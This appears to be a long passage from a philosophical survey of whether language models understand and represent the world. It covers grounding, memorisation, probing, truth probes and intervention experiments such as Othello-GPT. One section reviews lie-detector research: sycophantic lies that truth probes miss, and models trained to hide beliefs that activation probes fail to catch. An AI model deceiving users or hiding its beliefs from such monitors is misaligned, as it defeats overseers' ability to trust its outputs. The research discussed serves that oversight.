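In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can reply enthusiastically because B used to praise such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself.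 The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The story contains both a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour. The prediction has held up poorly for language models, since current chatbots, which learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that this advice might come from patterns in advice that other people wrote, and that their main claim was about meaning.

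That claim is harder to assess. They are right that the text contains no bears, but it can still carry information about bears, just as a fuel gauge carries information about a tank without containing any fuel. Philosophers of language give several incompatible accounts of what else a word or an internal state needs in order to be about bears.

### Replies to Bender and Koller

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) draw on a tradition in which what a word refers to depends on how a community uses it. Hilary Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to those trees. The words in a model's training data have the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this may be enough for a model's words to refer, even if the model has had no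 contact with the things they refer to. Much depends on whether a model can count as a member of the community, which might require it to intend to use words as others do.

If they are right, the octopus's "bear" might refer to bears, but that wouldn't help A much. Putnam's case shows that someone can refer to elms while knowing very little about them, so inherited reference is weak evidence of understanding.

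Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look for meaning in *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts. On this view, grasping "bear" is largely a matter of connecting it appropriately with "animal", "dangerous", "fur" and so on. Text is full of information about such connections. The account also handles words like "unicorn", which have a meaning but refer to nothing. Of the replies, this one comes closest to the idea of understanding as a grasp of how things in a domain relate to one another.

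A standard objection is that the relations among concepts don't, on their own, determine what the concepts are about. Someone with a table of the distances between unnamed cities can draw an accurate map but can't tell which way is north, or whether the map is a mirror image. Adding more relations may rule out more wrong interpretations, but it isn't clear that this ever leaves just one. Piantadosi and Hill accept that researchers can't determine a model's conceptual roles from its architecture, training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the facts that Bender and Koller start from can't settle the question either way.

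Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that an internal state can be about the world if it carries information about the world and a selection process kept it for that reason. They are relying on the idea of function used in biology. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth, since it rewards plausible continuations. Post-training can supply that pressure. If raters prefer the answer "Burundi" because Burundi is south of Rwanda, training favours internal states that represent the geography correctly.

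One weakness of this reply is that raters reward what looks true to them, so a state's function may be to track what raters believe or like. This is less likely when a program checks the answers, but the answers a program can check are mostly about mathematics and code. The octopus received neither kind of feedback. If A had rewarded it whenever its advice worked, it would have been more like a chatbot after post-training.

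### Images and tools

Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained on form alone, so it does not cover the many current models that accept images as well as text. A photo of the bear would carry information about that particular bear, including things A never mentioned. But the network still receives the photo as a list of numbers, much as Searle said of the robot's camera, and it could learn to match captions to pictures without learning much about bears. Mollo and Millière argue that neither image input nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to refer to things.

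A web search tool mostly gives a model more text, though that text may be about current events. Running a program shows what the program actually does, which can reveal that the model was wrong. If developers also reward the model for code that works, the selection argument becomes stronger. None of this guarantees that the model can apply a concept correctly across varied uses.

The grounding argument bears on whether a model's internal states represent the world or only text. If understanding requires contact with the world, the argument bears on understanding too. It is strongest against a model that learned only from text and had no feedback about truth, though even then it depends on a disputed theory of meaning. It has almost no bearing on reasoning, because inference doesn't need grounded words. Anyone told that all wugs are fips and that Dax is a wug can conclude that Dax is a fip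 without knowing what any of these things are.

### How much a model can store

A model may do well because it has memorised the answers. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can memorise. They trained transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could improve their predictions only by memorising. As the researchers added data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (adjustable value). Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised this capacity only slightly.

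Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. If the same rate holds for a model of this size, its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits}$$

or about 3.6 gigabytes. That is 0.002 bits for each token of training text. Storing a token exactly takes much more, even for a model that knows English well enough to guess most of it. At 2 bits per token, which is probably too low, the whole corpus would need 30 trillion bits, roughly a thousand times the model's capacity.

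The same calculation for Karvonen's chess network gives 180 million bits for 16 million games, or about 11 bits per game. That's enough to pick out one of about 2,000 possibilities, but there are already 8,902 ways to play the first three moves of a game (two by White and one by Black). Popular openings can be stored in fewer bits than rare ones, but the network can't have stored more than a small fraction of its games in full.

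So a language model can't be a Blockhead that stores its whole training corpus, but it can still memorize a lot. At 2 bits per token, Llama's 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 14 billion tokens, or some 100,000 books, if they stored nothing else. A test with a few thousand questions would easily fit, and the model is more likely to have memorized it if copies appeared on many websites, so the storage limit doesn't rule out contamination.

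The storage limit also doesn't refute a more careful sceptical view, described by Millière and Buckner, that language models *interpolate*, meaning that they do well on cases sufficiently like their training examples but fail to generalise reliably beyond them. A network that can't store its data has to rely on regularities, but these may be shallow, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun. The storage limit bears on understanding and reasoning indirectly, by ruling out wholesale memorisation as an explanation of good answers. It isn't positive evidence of either, and it leaves open what the network's internal states represent.

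## Representation: reading information from internal states

Researchers can study what a network represents by examining its activations directly. Yetman (2024), in *Representation in Large Language Models*, argues that behavioural benchmarks alone can't establish what a network represents, because different underlying competences can produce the same performance.

### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept three conditions for representation: information, use and the possibility of error. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes these conditions testable. Harding applies them to a *pattern of activations*, the set of vectors that a network produces at one place across all the inputs of a task. A single vector isn't enough because it is only informative to someone who knows how it would have differed for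 another sentence.

To test the *information* criterion, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the inputs from the activations, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. To test *use*, they remove that information, change as little else as possible, and see whether the output gets worse. The *misrepresentation* criterion is that the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about a particular input. Harding's test for this is also an intervention.

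Harding's criteria include the possibility of misrepresentation, which is needed to explain errors. She imagines that BERT, an older language model, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT is supposed to track a word's part of speech and misrepresents this one. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that different theories can use in different ways, and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient for representation.

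### The frog and the bee

A standard example in philosophy shows why the information criterion isn't enough. A frog snaps at a passing fly because a state in its visual system becomes active when small dark things fly past. A bee activates the same state, so the frog snaps at that too and gets stung. We would like to say that the frog mistook the bee for a fly, but if the state represents whatever it correlates with, it represents flies or bees, and the frog made no mistake. Every other apparent error can be explained away by adding its cause to the things the state represents. Saying that the state represents whatever it correlates with best doesn't help, because in a garden with more bees than flies it would then represent bees.

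The usual solution is to ask what the state is for, as Mollo and Millière do for language models. Frogs with this state left more offspring because it led them to food, and snapping at bees didn't contribute to that success. The state's function is therefore to signal food, and it is in error when it responds to a bee. Harding gives the example of *varitel semantics*, in which a state represents a property if its correlation with the property helps explain how the system performs a *task function*, a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

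This gives a standard of correctness, but not always a unique one. Natural selection favoured frogs that snapped at flies, at food, and at small dark moving things, since in the frogs' habitat these were mostly the same. If the frogs were selected for snapping at small dark moving things, snapping at the bee isn't an error. The task is easier to specify for an artificial network, because developers choose what to optimise. If training kept a state because it varied with the grammatical number of the subject, the state is wrong whenever it takes its singular value after "The keys". Harding points out that specifying the task is still complicated in practice. Pretraining and post-training optimise different things, and researchers often want to explain how a model does a task that nobody trained it for.

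### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry the number of the subject in phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The procedure is as follows:

1. Write a few thousand such phrases and label each one singular or plural according to its subject. Include many like "The key to the cabinets", so that the nearest noun doesn't give the answer away.
2. Run each phrase through the model and record the activation vector at the last word, at one chosen layer. The position matters. The vectors for "key" and "keys" differ from the start, so finding the number there would be unsurprising, but it can reach "cabinet" only if attention has carried it over.
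3. Set aside some of the phrases for testing, preferably ones whose nouns don't appear in the rest.
4. Train the probe on the remaining vectors and their labels. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure how often the probe is right on the phrases set aside.

The simplest common probe is *linear*. It multiplies each number in the activation vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

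$$P(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If the vector had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1 with $b = 0$, the total would be 2.5 and the probability of a plural subject would be about 92%. Real vectors are much longer, with 4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights of a successful probe define a direction in the space of these vectors along which singular and plural subjects separate.

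Harding connects the probe's score to a standard measure of information. If $Z$ is the property, the mutual information between $Z$ and the activations is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once the activations are known. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. When half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. This is only a lower bound. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that this type of probe can't read.

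### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In an extreme case, the activations encode only the identity of the word the model has just read, and the probe memorises a list of plural nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this with a *control task*, which assigns each word a random label and uses that label every time the word occurs. No fact about language predicts these labels, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

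Suppose a researcher trains two probes to predict whether a noun is singular or plural from the activations at the noun itself, with the same nouns in training and testing. For the control task, the researcher labels each noun form by coin toss, so "key" and "keys" might both be heads while "piano" is tails.

| Probe | Accuracy on number | Accuracy on coin labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
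| Large neural network | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| Linear | 95% | 62% | 33 points |

The large probe scores higher, at 98%, but it could have achieved nearly all of that score by memorising individual nouns. Its score is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode grammatical number itself. The linear probe is poor at memorising, so its 95% score more likely depends on something plural nouns have in common.

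Hewitt and Liang found a similar gap when they probed ELMo, a pre-transformer language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity, the difference between the two scores, from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

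*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. Its method, which uses prompts to get the answer from the language model, scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.8 points below its score on the real labels. By this measure, it was the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Activations usually carry the identity of the word, so some success on random labels comes from reading the model. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't show that the property is missing.

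Even a highly selective probe may be reading a property that goes along with the target, because random word labels only rule out memorised words. For example, a probe trained only on phrases like "The keys to the cabinets" could be reading the number of the second noun rather than the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property.

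Researchers can control for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a reasoning trace would recover the correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the trace succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. To control for this, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they were using more than position.

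### Probes for truth

Probes can also be trained to detect whether a statement is true. A probe that worked could serve as a lie detector, flagging when a model writes one thing while its internal states mark another as true. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes did well on topics they hadn't been trained on, which suggested that they had found a general marker of truth.

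Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used three late layers, so the table gives ranges. About half the statements in each set were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
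|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the probes' training data included the original versions of the test statements and several hundred negated statements about the other topic. The probes still did only slightly better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general. That feature can't simply be whether the statement would be true without "not", because a probe that ignored "not" would have got only about 18% of the negated scientific facts right.

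### When a state is like a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein draw on such failures to propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. A state can meet these conditions to different degrees.

*Accuracy* means that what we decode from the state is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the facts. Beliefs can help explain why a model does well only if many of them are true. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled, unambiguous facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

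*Coherence* means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the state should mark exactly one of the two as true. Burns and colleagues used coherence to train probes without any true or false labels, but these also failed Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. What most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth, so a probe trained this way could track either one.

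*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers couldn't read a model's view on a question whose answer they don't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth differently in each subject, and that it would then still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity therefore looks more like a requirement for a good lie detector than for having beliefs.

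*Use* means that the model draws on the state to decide what to write, as it would draw on a belief. This is harder to test when the state represents truth than when it represents grammar. If someone changes a model's record of the subject from plural to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on whether the model is trying to inform or deceive.

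Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and their use condition is similar to Harding's. They don't need a separate misrepresentation criterion, because a state that marks statements as true can mark a false one as true. Their conditions apply to internal states, but some philosophers hold that a system can have beliefs without any internal state that meets such conditions, if attributing beliefs best explains its behaviour.

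### Do truth probes generalise?

Newer studies have found probes that handle negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models, including the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

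Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, but those from the middle layers generalised well. The layer 7 probe would have seemed an excellent detector of truth if it had been tested only on the first kind of statement, although it was picking up something else.

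This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their model was older, and they followed Azaria and Mitchell in using multilayer probes, which have more capacity to learn incidental features than linear probes. Either difference might account for the failure.

Poulis and colleagues also found limits unrelated to negation. Probes could detect the truth of arithmetic statements only at later layers, and they generalised worse when checking a statement took several steps. Instructing the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the direction the probes found.

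In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth in Llama 3.3 70B also work on other kinds. A probe trained on any one of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four. These probes failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect such lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and gave an answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. Some of these may not be lies, because the supposed expert could have persuaded the model.

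Ying and colleagues argue that a general truth direction could exist even if probes transfer poorly between domains, because a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of general and domain-specific features. A single probe they trained on all domains together did well on all of them. They still think a probe needs examples of sycophantic lies in its training data to detect such lies reliably, which is a serious limitation for detecting kinds of lies that nobody has anticipated.

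Tests designed specifically for lie detection have been discouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tried failed, particularly at telling a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested two activation probes and two other lie detectors. All four tended to do better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lying. But the activation probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hide beliefs. Cooney had verified these beliefs from the models' reasoning traces. Only a detector that read the traces still performed well, partly because this way of verifying beliefs favoured beliefs that appear in the traces.

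These results are evidence that several kinds of plain factual statement share a truth direction, at least in some layers of some models. There is much weaker evidence that a single direction also marks truth in what a model says under social pressure, in character or after training to deceive.

### Readable but not causal

A network may not use the direction in its activations that is good for reading a property. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared how well a property could be read from a direction with how much the network used that direction, at different points in training. The study covered six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models released with copies saved throughout training. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was tested at eight points. In four groups of simple tasks, Xun trained a linear probe to read a target variable from the activations,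 then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. Xun compared this change with the effect of pushes of the same size in random directions.

The probes scored at least 0.99 at every model size from the earliest point tested, step 1,000 of 143,000. The pushes had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, they made the right answer less likely. They helped in only one, the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

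Xun claims in the subtitle that internal representations "become readable before they become causal", but the data hardly show them becoming causal. With 48 combinations and the threshold Xun used, we would expect about one positive result by chance. The failures to find an effect are also limited evidence that there is none. In the two largest models, measurement noise was about twice the largest effect found anywhere in the study. By the end of training, the largest model's own answers also distinguished right from wrong fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909, so information about the answer was reaching the output by some route. The study supports the narrower point that an almost perfect probe can find a direction that has little or no measurable effect on the answer.

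The researcher supplies the probe, while the later layers of the network have their own way of reading the activations. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for that unknown process, and argues that a good one should be no more complex than necessary and should fit the architecture of the layers it stands in for. Even with such a probe, the network may read the property along a different direction, or not read it at all.

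A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain information in a form that a probe of that type can extract. This is easy to achieve, because the input can already contain the information. The words "The keys to the cabinet" show that the subject is plural, and Hewitt and Liang note that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A simple, selective probe that generalises to new cases gives better evidence that the network has organised the information in a usable way, but, as Millière and Buckner stress, decoding alone is correlational. For example, Karvonen's classifier showed only that the board was available in his chess network's activations, and his edits provided the evidence that the network used it.

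## Representation: changing internal states and watching the output

A probe that reads "plural" from a model's activations meets Harding's information criterion. To test whether the model uses that information, and whether the information can be wrong, researchers need an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations to see how the output changes. Artificial networks suit this method well because a researcher can set any activation to any value, rerun the same sentence and compare the outputs.

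### Removing the number of the subject

The crudest intervention is *ablation*, in which researchers switch off some neurons to see what the network can no longer do. But as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, networks usually spread a piece of information over many neurons, which also help carry other information. Switching off every neuron that helps carry "plural" would disrupt a lot of other information, so researchers often remove a direction instead.

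Take the two-number vector $h = (1.5, 0.5)$ and the probe with weights $w = (2, -1)$ from the earlier example, which gave a total of 2.5 and so favoured "plural". To remove what this probe reads, we subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w = (1.5, 0.5) - \frac{2.5}{5}(2, -1) = (0.5, 1)$$

The probe's total is now $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$, so it gives 50%, as it would for any sentence altered this way. The part of the vector at right angles to $w$ stays the same. A new probe might still recover the number along some other direction, so researchers train one on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe can. This method is called *iterative nullspace projection*.

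Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied this method to BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. BERT fills in a missing word using the words on both sides. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", it succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT normally does this well, but removing the information about grammatical number made it less accurate, so it had been using that information.

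The experiment also showed that BERT uses separate directions for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs. Researchers could not have detected this from the score of a single probe trained on nouns and verbs together, because that probe could read number almost perfectly. Lasri and colleagues also found that the information passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

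### Correcting an error

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". It may have misrepresented the subject as singular. Millière and Buckner describe how to test this explanation. If it is right, a probe should decode "singular" from the activations, and changing the activations so that the probe decodes "plural" should make the model write "are". If the probe already decodes "plural" before any change, the error probably occurs in a later step.

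Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (*Under the Hood*, 2018) ran a version of this test on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained probes to read from that memory, at each word, whether the subject was singular or plural. The probes on the upper layer were correct 91% of the time on average in sentences where the network went on to prefer the right verb, but only 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one.

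Giulianelli and colleagues then looked at sentences where a noun of the opposite number came three words after the subject. When the network got such a sentence wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after that noun. They take this to mean that the memory no longer contained the subject's number. But if the number were simply missing, the probes should score about 50%, not well below it. So unless the low score was noise (the test sets had at most 100 sentences), the memory had more likely switched to the wrong noun's number.

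In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject. So the researchers corrected the memory just after the subject and let the network process the rest of the sentence unaided. Before the correction, it chose the right verb in 78.1% of a set of difficult sentences, and in 70.7% of nonsense versions made by substituting random words. The correction raised its accuracy considerably. The network had to carry the corrected grammatical number past at least three other words to the verb, so the correction is less likely to have worked by directly making plural verbs more probable, as a change just before the verb might have.

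This experiment comes about as close as any can to detecting a misrepresentation, but it still relies on the assumption that training selected the state to track the subject's grammatical number. Without that assumption, it shows only that the state affects the verb.

### Copying activations between runs

Researchers often don't know in advance which direction to change. *Activation patching* gets round this by copying activations from one run of the model into another:

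1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the first.

If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carried information the model used to choose the city. Repeating the third step for every component shows where in the network the information matters.

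Millière and Buckner describe a similar 2021 experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who used language models given extra training on short texts about liquids in beakers. One text described draining a first beaker, and another described draining a second. The researchers took the activations for the first text and replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. Neither text said that both beakers were empty, but the model then produced continuations that fitted two empty beakers more often than it did from either text alone. The same swap had no such effect in a similar network with random weights, so the swap alone didn't explain the result. Some continuations were still inconsistent with both beakers being empty, so the model's record of them was only approximate.

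### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in written records of games. One version learned from championship games and another from computer-generated games, and neither version was given the rules or a board. They chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

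The version trained on computer-generated games has 8 layers and represents each token with 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which start with discs on them. Its training games were made of randomly chosen legal moves, so they contained no strategy to learn. After training, it nearly always predicted legal moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer were reliable. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, then looked at which moves the network predicted.

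An example worked out from the rules of Othello shows what such an edit should do. With rows numbered from the top, Black starts on e4 and d5 and White on d4 and e5. Black opens on d3, which turns the disc on d4 black. A researcher might then change only the network's record of d4 from black back to white.

| Disc on d4 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|
| Black (the real board) | c3, c5, e3 |
| White (the edited board) | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 |

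A network that uses its record should stop predicting c3 and start predicting d2, d6 and f4. It can't have memorised these predictions from a game, because Black's first move always turns a disc over, so no game can reach the edited position. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the edited boards.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description of the same record in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network marks each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This explains why the linear probes failed. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when

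$$m \times t = +1$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ separates the black discs from the white ones. But a linear probe for $m$ itself works well. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the model's record of the board by adding a vector, for example to push an empty square towards "belongs to the player about to move", and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

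Millière and Buckner report that Hazineh and colleagues (2023) repeated the edits on Othello networks of different depths. The record affected the predictions in deeper networks, mostly from the middle layers, but not in shallow ones.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven reached up to 99% accuracy when their internal features were matched to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models. Yuan and Søgaard call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. It is stronger evidence that different designs learn the board, but matching features doesn't show whether a network uses them. The evidence that networks do use them still comes mainly from the experiments that edit internal states.

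### Three meanings of "world model"

People describe Othello-GPT as having a *world model*, but they use the term for claims of very different strength. Drawing on distinctions in Millière and Buckner, we can separate three:

- *State tracking*: the network keeps an internal record of how things currently stand, the relations within the record mirror those in the domain, and the network's success depends on it.
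- *Global coherence*: the record and the way the network updates it respect the rules of the whole domain. For instance, if two different games lead to the same position, the network treats them alike from then on.
- *Simulation*: the network can run the record forward to work out what would happen if it made a certain move, before it makes one.

The edits to Othello-GPT and to Karvonen's chess network are good evidence that the networks track the state of the board, but they reveal little about whether the networks simulate future moves. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT does this, and doing it wouldn't have improved its predictions in training, since the next move in a random game depends only on the current board. Karvonen's network learned from games that people were trying to win, so looking ahead could have improved its predictions. But changing its record of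 the current board doesn't test whether it looks ahead. A better test would be to search the activations for representations of positions that the game hasn't reached yet, change them, and see whether the network picks a different move.

### Tests of coherence

Later analysis of Othello-GPT, by a group that included Karvonen, is evidence against global coherence. According to Millière and Buckner, the network seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent local rules that sometimes conflict. The network adds their results together. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to c3 and there is a disc on d4, that disc probably now belongs to that player. The rule is often right, and when it's wrong, the combined results of other rules may override it. This is compatible with state tracking, because a network can use a record of the board even if it built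 that record from unreliable rules. But we shouldn't expect such a record to be right in unusual positions.

A high rate of correct predictions doesn't rule this out. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that picked columns at random would make legal moves most of the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed comparing whole sequences. For example, if two routes through a city end at the same corner, the same turns should be possible afterwards.

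Their Manhattan taxi-route network did badly on such tests, although its directions were accurate. The street map they reconstructed from its routes was physically impossible, and the network performed poorly when they forced it to take detours. A detour can bring the network to a familiar corner by an unfamiliar route. That shouldn't affect its directions if it represents its location, but it can disrupt them badly if the network relies on what usually follows a familiar sequence of turns.

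Balogh and Jelasity (2026) made the test harder in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks using four training methods on six sets of games, three random and three from human or computer play. They call a network *sound* if it never responds to a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move. To find violations, they had adversaries play White against each network from 1,000 ten-move openings. The most effective adversary chose whichever legal move led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

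None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. One of these, trained on 10 million random games, played an illegal move in 97% of its games against this adversary and in 67% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

A network trained on 16 million human games did much better against the same adversary, making an illegal move in just under 39% of games, partly because its games stayed close to familiar ones. When Balogh and Jelasity began each game with 60 random legal moves, the figure rose to 86%. Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The rules for moving pieces don't change with the length of the game, so these networks had learned something narrower than the rules.

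This is strong evidence that these networks don't have a complete and coherent grasp of the rules of chess. But soundness is a very strict standard. Strong human players occasionally make illegal moves too, and we don't conclude from this that they have no model of the board.

Balogh and Jelasity also claim that the board a probe reads has no causal role in most of their networks. An adversary that tried to make the probe misread the board was fairly weak, and the illegal moves it did provoke were usually illegal on the probe's board too. In the network trained on human games, only 19% of these moves would have been legal on that board. So the correct board was available in the activations while the network made an illegal move.

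However, they read the board from the last layer. After that layer, the network only turns its final vector into probabilities, so a record of the board there could do little even if earlier layers had relied on one. Their finding is therefore compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT's middle layers, though it does show that the readable board in the last layer isn't what keeps the network's moves legal.

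### The limits of intervention

An edit meant to change one feature may change others. Networks can store more features in a vector than it has numbers, but the features' directions then overlap. Millière and Buckner discuss this as *superposition*. If the directions for "plural" and "past tense" have an overlap (cosine) of 0.3, a push of 10 units towards "plural" also moves the vector 3 units towards "past tense". A large enough push can also produce activations that no real text would produce, and a failure at agreement may then only reflect a general breakdown of the network.

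Researchers can check for general damage by pushing equally hard in random directions, as Xun did, or by testing whether unrelated abilities survive. It also helps if the predicted effect is very specific. General damage could easily make Othello-GPT stop predicting c3, but it's hard to see how it alone would make the model predict exactly the moves that had become legal.

An edit that has no effect is also inconclusive. After every linear trace of the subject's grammatical number is removed, the network may still encode it in a form that linear probes can't find, or may store a second copy at another word.

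Another problem is that several descriptions of an internal state may fit the evidence equally well. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a question of *identifiability*. Hypotheses that no available observation or intervention can tell apart form an *equivalence class*, and the evidence can at best narrow the choice to that class. The paper gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

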